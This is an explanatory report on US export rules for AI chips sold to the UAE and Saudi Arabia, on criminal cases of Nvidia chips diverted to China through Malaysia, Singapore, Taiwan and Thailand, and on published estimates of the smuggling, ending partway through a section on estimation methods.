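# Evidence on AI chip smuggling to China and what it implies for chip exports to the Gulf

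## US rules on AI chip exports to the Gulf and what they say about diversion

AI chips are processors that perform the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing their military and intelligence uses. Many chips reached China anyway, through companies in third countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have set out to build very large data centres with the same chips. The United States has approved sales to both, on terms meant to keep China from obtaining the chips or using their computing power.

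The US controls chip exports mainly through export licences, which are permissions to ship controlled items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Applicants tell BIS what they want to ship, who will receive it and for what use, and BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions on the recipient. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a chip's owner may need a second licence to send it to another country or transfer it to another firm in the same country. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends largely on which BIS Country Group the destination is in. Group A:5 covers close American allies, D:4 covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

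Diversion means sending a controlled chip to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or authorised. Smuggling, a narrower term, means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of US export rules. Remote access means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent computing time this way legally. An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are in the declared place and used for the declared purpose. Because chip models differ greatly in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, that would provide the same computing capacity.

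### From the first China controls to the Gulf approvals

The controls of October 2022 required licences for advanced chips going to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new rule kept the China-wide requirement and covered more products and countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in Country Group D:4, so from 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to either country.

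In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it added a control on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf remained.

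The announcement left exporters unsure about Chinese companies operating outside China. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. It reasoned that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and so remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement to the same date in November 2023. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai or Riyadh therefore counts as a Chinese buyer. Identifying the real buyer is harder, particularly when the declared customer is a pass-through company, which buys chips in its own name and sends them on.

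President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, just after dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE reached a technology cooperation deal that covered AI and semiconductors, and American technology companies announced many projects with Emirati and Saudi partners. Chip deliveries lagged well behind these announcements. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a commentary in the online national security law journal Just Security, licence approvals moved slowly, and Commerce reportedly withheld them until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges.

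The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued on 19 November 2025, authorised G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 is a model in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of them would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

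Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It added only that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements and would monitor compliance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the companies must report, whether inspectors may count the chips, or which customers the companies must turn away. According to a secondhand account in Just Security, the licences also limited Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, but the account does not give the wording of the limit.

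The US government could have published the terms of its 2025 Gulf approvals, but only the government and the companies can see them, so outsiders cannot assess whether they would work. In contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its terms for selling certain chips to China itself in a January 2026 rule. Under that rule, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

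### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

By the summer of 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of chips, of undisclosed size. On 10 July, BIS replaced the case-by-case approach for the UAE's most important buyers. The Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) described the move as a sign of strengthening relations with an ally that had become important to US strategy towards Iran.

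*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moves the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological concerns) and D:4 to A:5. Membership of A:5 would ordinarily end the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE except for recipients on a new list, supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the export regulations. The rule also makes a general permission called License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers military items, some commercial satellites and other sensitive goods, available to most of the same recipients.

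| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Goods under STA | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None stated |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence, with a stated intention to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
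| All others, including unlisted state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence | No | Not applicable |

The date beside G42 and Core42 reflects a bargain about ownership, under which BIS expects both to become American companies by 6 April 2027. If they do not, they must apply to keep their status, and their approval lapses automatically on that day unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

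A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant the result within five more days. BIS has committed to weighing each applicant's compliance capabilities and track record for STA, but it sets out no criteria for chips. The rule also has no procedure for removing a company that breaks the terms. BIS could presumably remove one by amending the supplement, since it issued the whole rule without public notice or comment, but the rule does not require it to act on evidence of diversion or define what would count as such evidence.

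A listed company still has two kinds of duty. First, the exemption holds only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot pass chips to an unlisted Emirati firm or ship them to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the purchaser and any intermediary need not be listed for STA shipments, and the exemption for chips likewise depends only on the final recipient and the end users. Second, the company must comply with part 744 of the regulations, which BIS expressly left in force. Part 744 contains the prohibitions that depend on who will use an item and for what, including the requirement for firms with a Chinese parent.

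These prohibitions come with no mechanism for checking whether a company has complied. The rule sets no security standard for chips that arrive without a licence and does not require anyone to report where they are. A Just Security commentary argues that G42 and similar firms now have "near-unfettered access" and can buy millions of chips without the conditions that Commerce imposed on earlier shipments. The commentary is right about the conditions, but "near-unfettered" is somewhat too strong, given the expiry date and part 744. The rule does not address whether the unpublished conditions of November 2025 still apply to the chips that G42 received under them.

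The text covers diversion only briefly. BIS acknowledges that illicit procurement networks might exploit the UAE's favourable status and its "highly connected multi-modal logistics network". It cites two safeguards, an American export control officer stationed in the country and cooperation with Emirati authorities, but gives no figures for end-use checks. BIS estimates that exporters will file about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods concerned. That is a small saving, but each of those applications would have let officials examine a buyer before the goods left. Whether the remaining safeguards are adequate is disputed.

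### The November 2026 rule on data centres and diversion risk

None of these rules dealt directly with renting chips. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. A data centre in a third country could therefore lawfully buy American chips and, without moving them across a border, rent them to a Chinese company that could not lawfully have bought them.

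The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows this opening considerably. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence when they know that chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a significant volume of computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case.

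The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. This is low compared with the Gulf approvals. If a GB300 were only as fast as an H100, 760 chips would be about 2 per cent of what either G42 or Humain received permission to buy in 2025. A GB300 is several times faster, so the actual share is smaller.

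Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and replicate data as a single whole, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting one large cluster between two buildings. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, whoever holds the chips needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use.

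This control applies to the Gulf, though it is not specific to it, and for the UAE it partly restores the limits on Chinese remote access that the July rule removed. Those limits were conditions of individual licences, so they lapsed for any company that no longer needed one. The new control is in part 744 of the regulations (section 744.24), so companies on the UAE list must still comply with it. Under the two rules, G42 may receive chips without a licence for its own use or for most customers, but it must obtain one before it supplies Chinese firms with more than the threshold amount. The rule leaves it free to rent to them below that threshold.

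The same rule is BIS's most explicit statement of where it expects diversion. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

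Neither Gulf state is among the five. The omission makes little practical difference to Saudi Arabia, which remains in D:4, so Humain and every other Saudi buyer still needs a licence. For the UAE, BIS's summary of the November changes includes none to the July list, so the listed companies have easier access to chips than a comparable firm in Singapore, a country through which prosecutors and reporters have traced diverted hardware. BIS may, however, downgrade the export control status of countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the new rule. The UAE, which entered Country Group A:5 only in July, has more to lose from a downgrade than most countries.

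## Cases of chips diverted through Singapore, Malaysia and other third countries

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, had already appeared in criminal cases about diverted Nvidia chips. Those cases are the most detailed evidence of how diversion works, but most of it is still allegation. The main exceptions are admissions by Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas trader, and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, who both pleaded guilty.

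| Prosecution | Route | Hardware and value | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Florida, then Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s; $3.89 million received | Four people charged |
| Hao Global | Texas, with declared buyers in the US, Malaysia and Thailand | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s exported or attempted; at least $160 million | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
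| Earthmade Computer | Los Angeles, then Malaysia and Singapore | Servers worth over $300 million | Owner charged |
| Super Micro | US, Taiwan, then an unnamed Southeast Asian country | Servers worth $2.5 billion, of which $510 million expressly traced to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | Singapore, then Malaysia | Servers worth about $390 million | Five people and six companies charged in Singapore |
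| Keelung case | Taiwan to China | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted in Taiwan |

### Front companies and resellers in the United States

The smallest American case involves Janford Realtor, a supposed property firm in Tampa, Florida. It had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two Chinese nationals and two US citizens in November 2025. The prosecutors allege that Janford acted as the buyer of chips bound for China. Dennis's *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (2026) reports that the group sent 400 A100s, a model from 2020, through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million in wire transfers from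 China. Agents stopped a second shipment, of 50 H200s. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power of the 400 A100s at the equivalent of 126 H100s.

Hao Global, a company near Houston, ran a larger operation. The company and its owner, Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in funding came from China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which draws on the court papers, puts the number of chips at more than 7,000. Hsu bought them by claiming he would resell them to customers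 in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand.

The $160 million covers both attempted and completed shipments. BIS investigators seized one shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, and Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips that investigators believe reached China, about a quarter of the total. The $160 million therefore greatly overstates the smuggling that succeeded.

Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company, while an undercover agent watched in a New Jersey warehouse. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly agreed to tell the people checking the goods not to mention China, and later discussed what story might persuade the authorities to release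 a detained shipment. The charges were unproved when the US Department of Justice announced them in December 2025.

The Earthmade case is the least tested in court. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024 and used false documents naming acceptable end users. The servers allegedly went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China.

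Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million over ten months in 2024. Shipping companies have little use for AI servers, so payments that large should have raised questions about the real buyer. One order was for 27 servers at a total of about $7.6 million. At that price per server, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers built by Super Micro Computer, a California company whose machines house Nvidia chips. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. They allegedly worked with the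 third defendant, Sun, and other brokers who had customers in China.

The declared customer was a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors identify only as Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Forged records listed Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the sales.

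Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure journalists often report incorrectly as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors have valued the deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went there. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying, and "most of the servers" went to China. If prosecutors prove that, the total value of servers sent to China is probably well above $510 million, though they have not calculated it.

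Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly controlled the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all its purchases.

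In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had filled the site with non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines after sending the real ones to China. One auditor allegedly never did the inspection. According to the television station KEYT's account of the indictment, Sun sent this auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers while the auditor was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense.

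Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again that December, when the Commerce Department carried out an end-use check. A recording from 18 December, the day before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and others removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at Company-1's law firm and answered the inspector's questions, according to EconoTimes.

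The US Department of Justice called this an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say whether it fooled the Commerce officer. An inspector cannot tell a working server from a replica by counting boxes and reading serial numbers, and the officer had no reason to expect these machines to be running because Company-1 was supposedly keeping them in storage.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. EconoTimes gives a later date, 12 November, for the plea agreement, which requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is due in September 2027. Sun has therefore admitted to a conspiracy to divert servers to China, but the plea does not establish the value of the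 servers or anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the three defendants had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Even if the company's account is true, its own checks were a poor safeguard, because one of the people accused of undermining them sat on its board.

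### Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore's prosecutors have charged the server buyers with deceiving suppliers about who would use the servers, so the prosecutors do not have to prove a breach of US export law. The case began in February 2025 with three men: Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie of the Aperia group, and Li Ming of a company called Luxuriate Your Life. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that Wei and Woon allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they bought between November 2023 and February 2025. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Epoch AI lists the hardware at $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for Li.

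By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. Shi Bingzhe, the most recent defendant, faces 41 charges. Two firms where Shi was an officer allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Those sales, if proved, would weaken Aperia's claim that it was the end user. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

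Convictions would not necessarily establish where the servers ended up, because prosecutors can prove that the defendants lied to suppliers without proving that anything reached China. Preliminary findings trace the servers only as far as Malaysia. Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are not a reliable guide to where its chips go either. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*), but a government minister told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. The larger figure mostly reflects where customers receive their invoices.

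Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers, or 57 per cent, entered China. As in the Hao Global case, the group handled many more servers than allegedly arrived. The defendants reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan Reportedly Indicted NVIDIA Employees For Exporting Prohibited AI Servers To China*).

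### Megaspeed and the Malaysian response

The suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, come mainly from journalists, and the company operates real data centres. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips at issue in all these cases) by November 2025, as part of hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites.

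The gap of roughly 50,000 between imports and Nvidia's count has several possible innocent explanations. When Nvidia counted, some chips may have been in transit, in storage or at a site it didn't include, and Megaspeed may have lawfully sent others to a third country. Malaysia's trade ministry says that the company's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports servers for its own use in rented data centres (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Having Chinese customers would not in itself be suspicious, because renting computing power to them from Malaysia was often legal at the time.

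Still, 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. The missing chips seem to be mostly Blackwells, which a cloud company would normally want to install quickly because they are expensive and earn nothing in storage. On 28 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang (republished by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). This strengthens the suspicion but does not establish that those chips came from Megaspeed's stock.

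Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners in Malaysia to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. While Congress was examining its business in China, Nvidia said on 30 November that a new compliance officer would report to its chief executive and board.

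On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later the ministry denied having cleared either company and said it was checking with customs whether their chips had left the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from American officials in its own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. A company operating in both countries could benefit from each government waiting for another to act.

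Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but it requires none for importing them, and data centres do not have to disclose who uses their machines. The permit system depends on exporters declaring their goods truthfully, and Hsu's shipping papers in the Hao Global case misdescribed them. To catch a similar scheme, customs officers would need to open shipments or compare imports with the chips installed.

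### What the cases share, and what they leave out

Every prosecution involves a buyer or end user that looked acceptable on paper, and the more convincing buyers obtained larger orders. A property firm with no property deals obtained a few hundred chips, while Company-1, which had warehouses, leases and allies inside the manufacturer, obtained $2.5 billion of servers. Sellers can screen out buyers like the property firm with a basic background check, but to screen out buyers like Company-1 they would need to know whether the buyer had enough power and space to run the servers.

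Until November 2026, exporters generally did not need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so US officials had no application to examine. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in one Los Angeles case said that shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore left with paperwork that appeared valid.

Detection therefore depended heavily on checks after delivery, and BIS had little money for them. CyberScoop reports that Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described "chronic underresourcing" at the bureau and said a single shipment of high-end chips cost more than its annual enforcement budget. The Super Micro case also shows that more inspections would not be enough if inspectors only count what they see.

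These are only the schemes that investigators found, sometimes by luck. Chua said Singapore's investigation followed an anonymous tip-off, and one seized shipment in the Hao Global case had incorrect shipping information. A more careful smuggler might have left neither clue. Charges can also come years after the alleged smuggling. Prosecutors date Earthmade's to 2023 and 2024 but did not indict its owner until September 2026, so the known cases probably underrepresent diversion in 2025 and 2026.

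Prosecutors describe no routes through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The cases don't show whether this is because licensing worked there, because few chips had arrived, or because investigators were looking elsewhere.

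## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

To calculate the total number of smuggled chips, researchers have to estimate the number that investigators missed, and they rely heavily on what journalists have learned from sellers in China.

### Press reports on China's resale market

The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) describes an order by an electrical appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers, each with eight H100s. The price was $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. A Malaysian broker arranged for the company to set up a shell company in Malaysia to hide the buyer's identity. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the broker then rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any inspectors from Nvidia, and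 the chips left for China some weeks later.

The Information's reporters interviewed people in eight smuggling networks. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that each network provided evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the eight networks' deals come to at least 16,000 chips.

Two newspapers tried to count the sellers in the same summer. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising Nvidia chips and contacted 25 of them. According to a summary by the news site Semafor, buyers could usually get chips within weeks, but in quantities better suited to a start-up or research institute than a technology giant. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them.

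The Times article *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by Swanson and Fu, cites a vendor who said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another business owner showed the reporters photographs and messages about a $103 million delivery of more than 2,000 chips, or about $50,000 each. China does not consider such sales illegal, which helps explain why sellers talked. Swanson and Fu still called the scale of the trade unclear.

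The largest press estimate covers the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, for China under the earlier rules. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott 2025), a Financial Times report, estimates that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of banned chips in that period, based on sales contracts and people with direct knowledge of the deals. One seller, Gate of the Era, and its affiliates accounted for close to $400 million. A rack of eight B200s, a Blackwell-generation chip, sold for up to $489,000, so that would be at least 6,500 chips.

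Distributors said sales fell noticeably after the US relaxed the H20 ban in July. Some buyers had evidently wanted a substitute for the H20 while it was banned, so multiplying the three-month figure by four would probably overstate the annual trade.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. This total is weak evidence. It may be too high because some listings were probably fake and different sellers may have advertised the same stock, but it also leaves out most large deals, which rarely go through public listings. Grunewald and Fist treat the search mainly as proof that a market exists.

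Researchers who trace individual shipments find far fewer chips. The Washington non-profit C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy fewer than 300 chips at the 2024 street price. Any estimate in the hundreds of thousands is therefore based mostly on inference.

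### The published estimates

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that probably a few hundred chips were smuggled in 2023, and that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Grunewald and Fist, who wrote the paper, later gave its middle estimate for 2024 as 12,500. By June 2025, after the press investigations, they had raised their median for 2024 to about 140,000, roughly eleven times as many.

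They calculated the new figure with a Monte Carlo simulation, and later researchers used the same method. The modeller gives each unknown quantity, such as the number of sellers, a range of plausible values and decides which are more likely. A computer then draws a value for each quantity at random, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. Half of the totals fall below the median, and a 90 per cent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. The width of the range reflects how unsure the modeller was about the inputs, and running more draws does not correct a bad input.

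The CNAS model has two routes. In one, small shell companies buy from resellers and supply sellers in China. In the other, real cloud companies in Southeast Asia buy tens of thousands of chips each and ship a large share of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using both routes in 2024. Prosecutors have since alleged that Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, was diverting servers on a similar scale, so the model may give large buyers too little weight. The model is also biased towards overestimating smuggling, because Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties.

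Published ranges around the estimate of 140,000 chips differ. Grunewald and Fist gave 10,000 to several hundred thousand, without a probability. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the ChinaTalk newsletter, gives a 90 per cent range of about 17,500 to 780,000. Epoch AI gives 20,000 to 800,000 in its text and 17,000 to 772,000 in a table. Rounding and repeated runs of the same random simulation would explain the small differences among the last three ranges, so the 90 per cent range is best read as roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

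ChinaTalk itself estimates that smugglers had brought a total of 452,000 H100e into China. Epoch AI dates this work to April 2025, but the article discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026, so it must have appeared between those charges and Epoch AI's report of 29 April 2026.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) adds CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 to a new simulated median of 312,000 for 2025. ChinaTalk counted every chip from 2024 as one H100e, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were slower A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range, 193,500 to 1,345,000, is also too wide, because it adds the two years' low ends together and their high ends together. Two extreme years in a row are less likely than one, unless the amounts smuggled in the two years are strongly correlated.

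Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the AI computing power inside China. Epoch AI estimates that the yearly flow tripled, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved more chips and partly because about half of the 2025 chips were much faster Blackwells.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
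|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | Chips a year, if smugglers made a concerted effort | Thousands to tens of thousands | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | Chips in 2024 | 140,000 | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | H100e, nearly all from 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | H100e through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

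### Estimating from sales in China

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and combined the results. Its resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import themselves.

For 2024 Epoch AI took both main inputs from CNAS: 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. With ranges this lopsided, a sensible midpoint comes from multiplying the two ends and taking the square root. That gives about 75.5 sellers and 1,565 chips each. Epoch AI's median for the share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers is 82 per cent. The calculation by hand is then:

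75.5 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 118,000 chips

118,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips

These inputs are midpoints of the published ranges, so the result only approximates the simulation. Epoch AI's published median for 2024, which also draws on its other method, is 169,000 chips. The two figures differ partly because a few very large sellers raise the average well above the midpoint.

The estimate depends far more on sales per seller than on the number of sellers, because the top of the range for sales is 59 times the bottom, while the range for sellers spans only a factor of four. When Grunewald and Fist averaged the press reports, they got only about 200 chips per seller per year, which would put the total at around 18,000 chips, an eighth of the result above. They set the range higher because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because they thought the largest smugglers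 might have escaped notice. This is reasonable, since one order of 4,800 chips equals a year's sales by 24 average sellers, but it means that most of the estimate depends on a handful of big deals and a judgement about how common they are.

Epoch AI had fewer reports for 2025, so it widened the range to 20 to 200 sellers. It also allowed for much larger sales per seller during the H20 ban, to account for companies like Gate of the Era.

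### Estimating from known diversion

Epoch AI's diversion method starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or unaccounted for, about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nine-tenths of this total, so the result would change little even if all the other cases were wrong.

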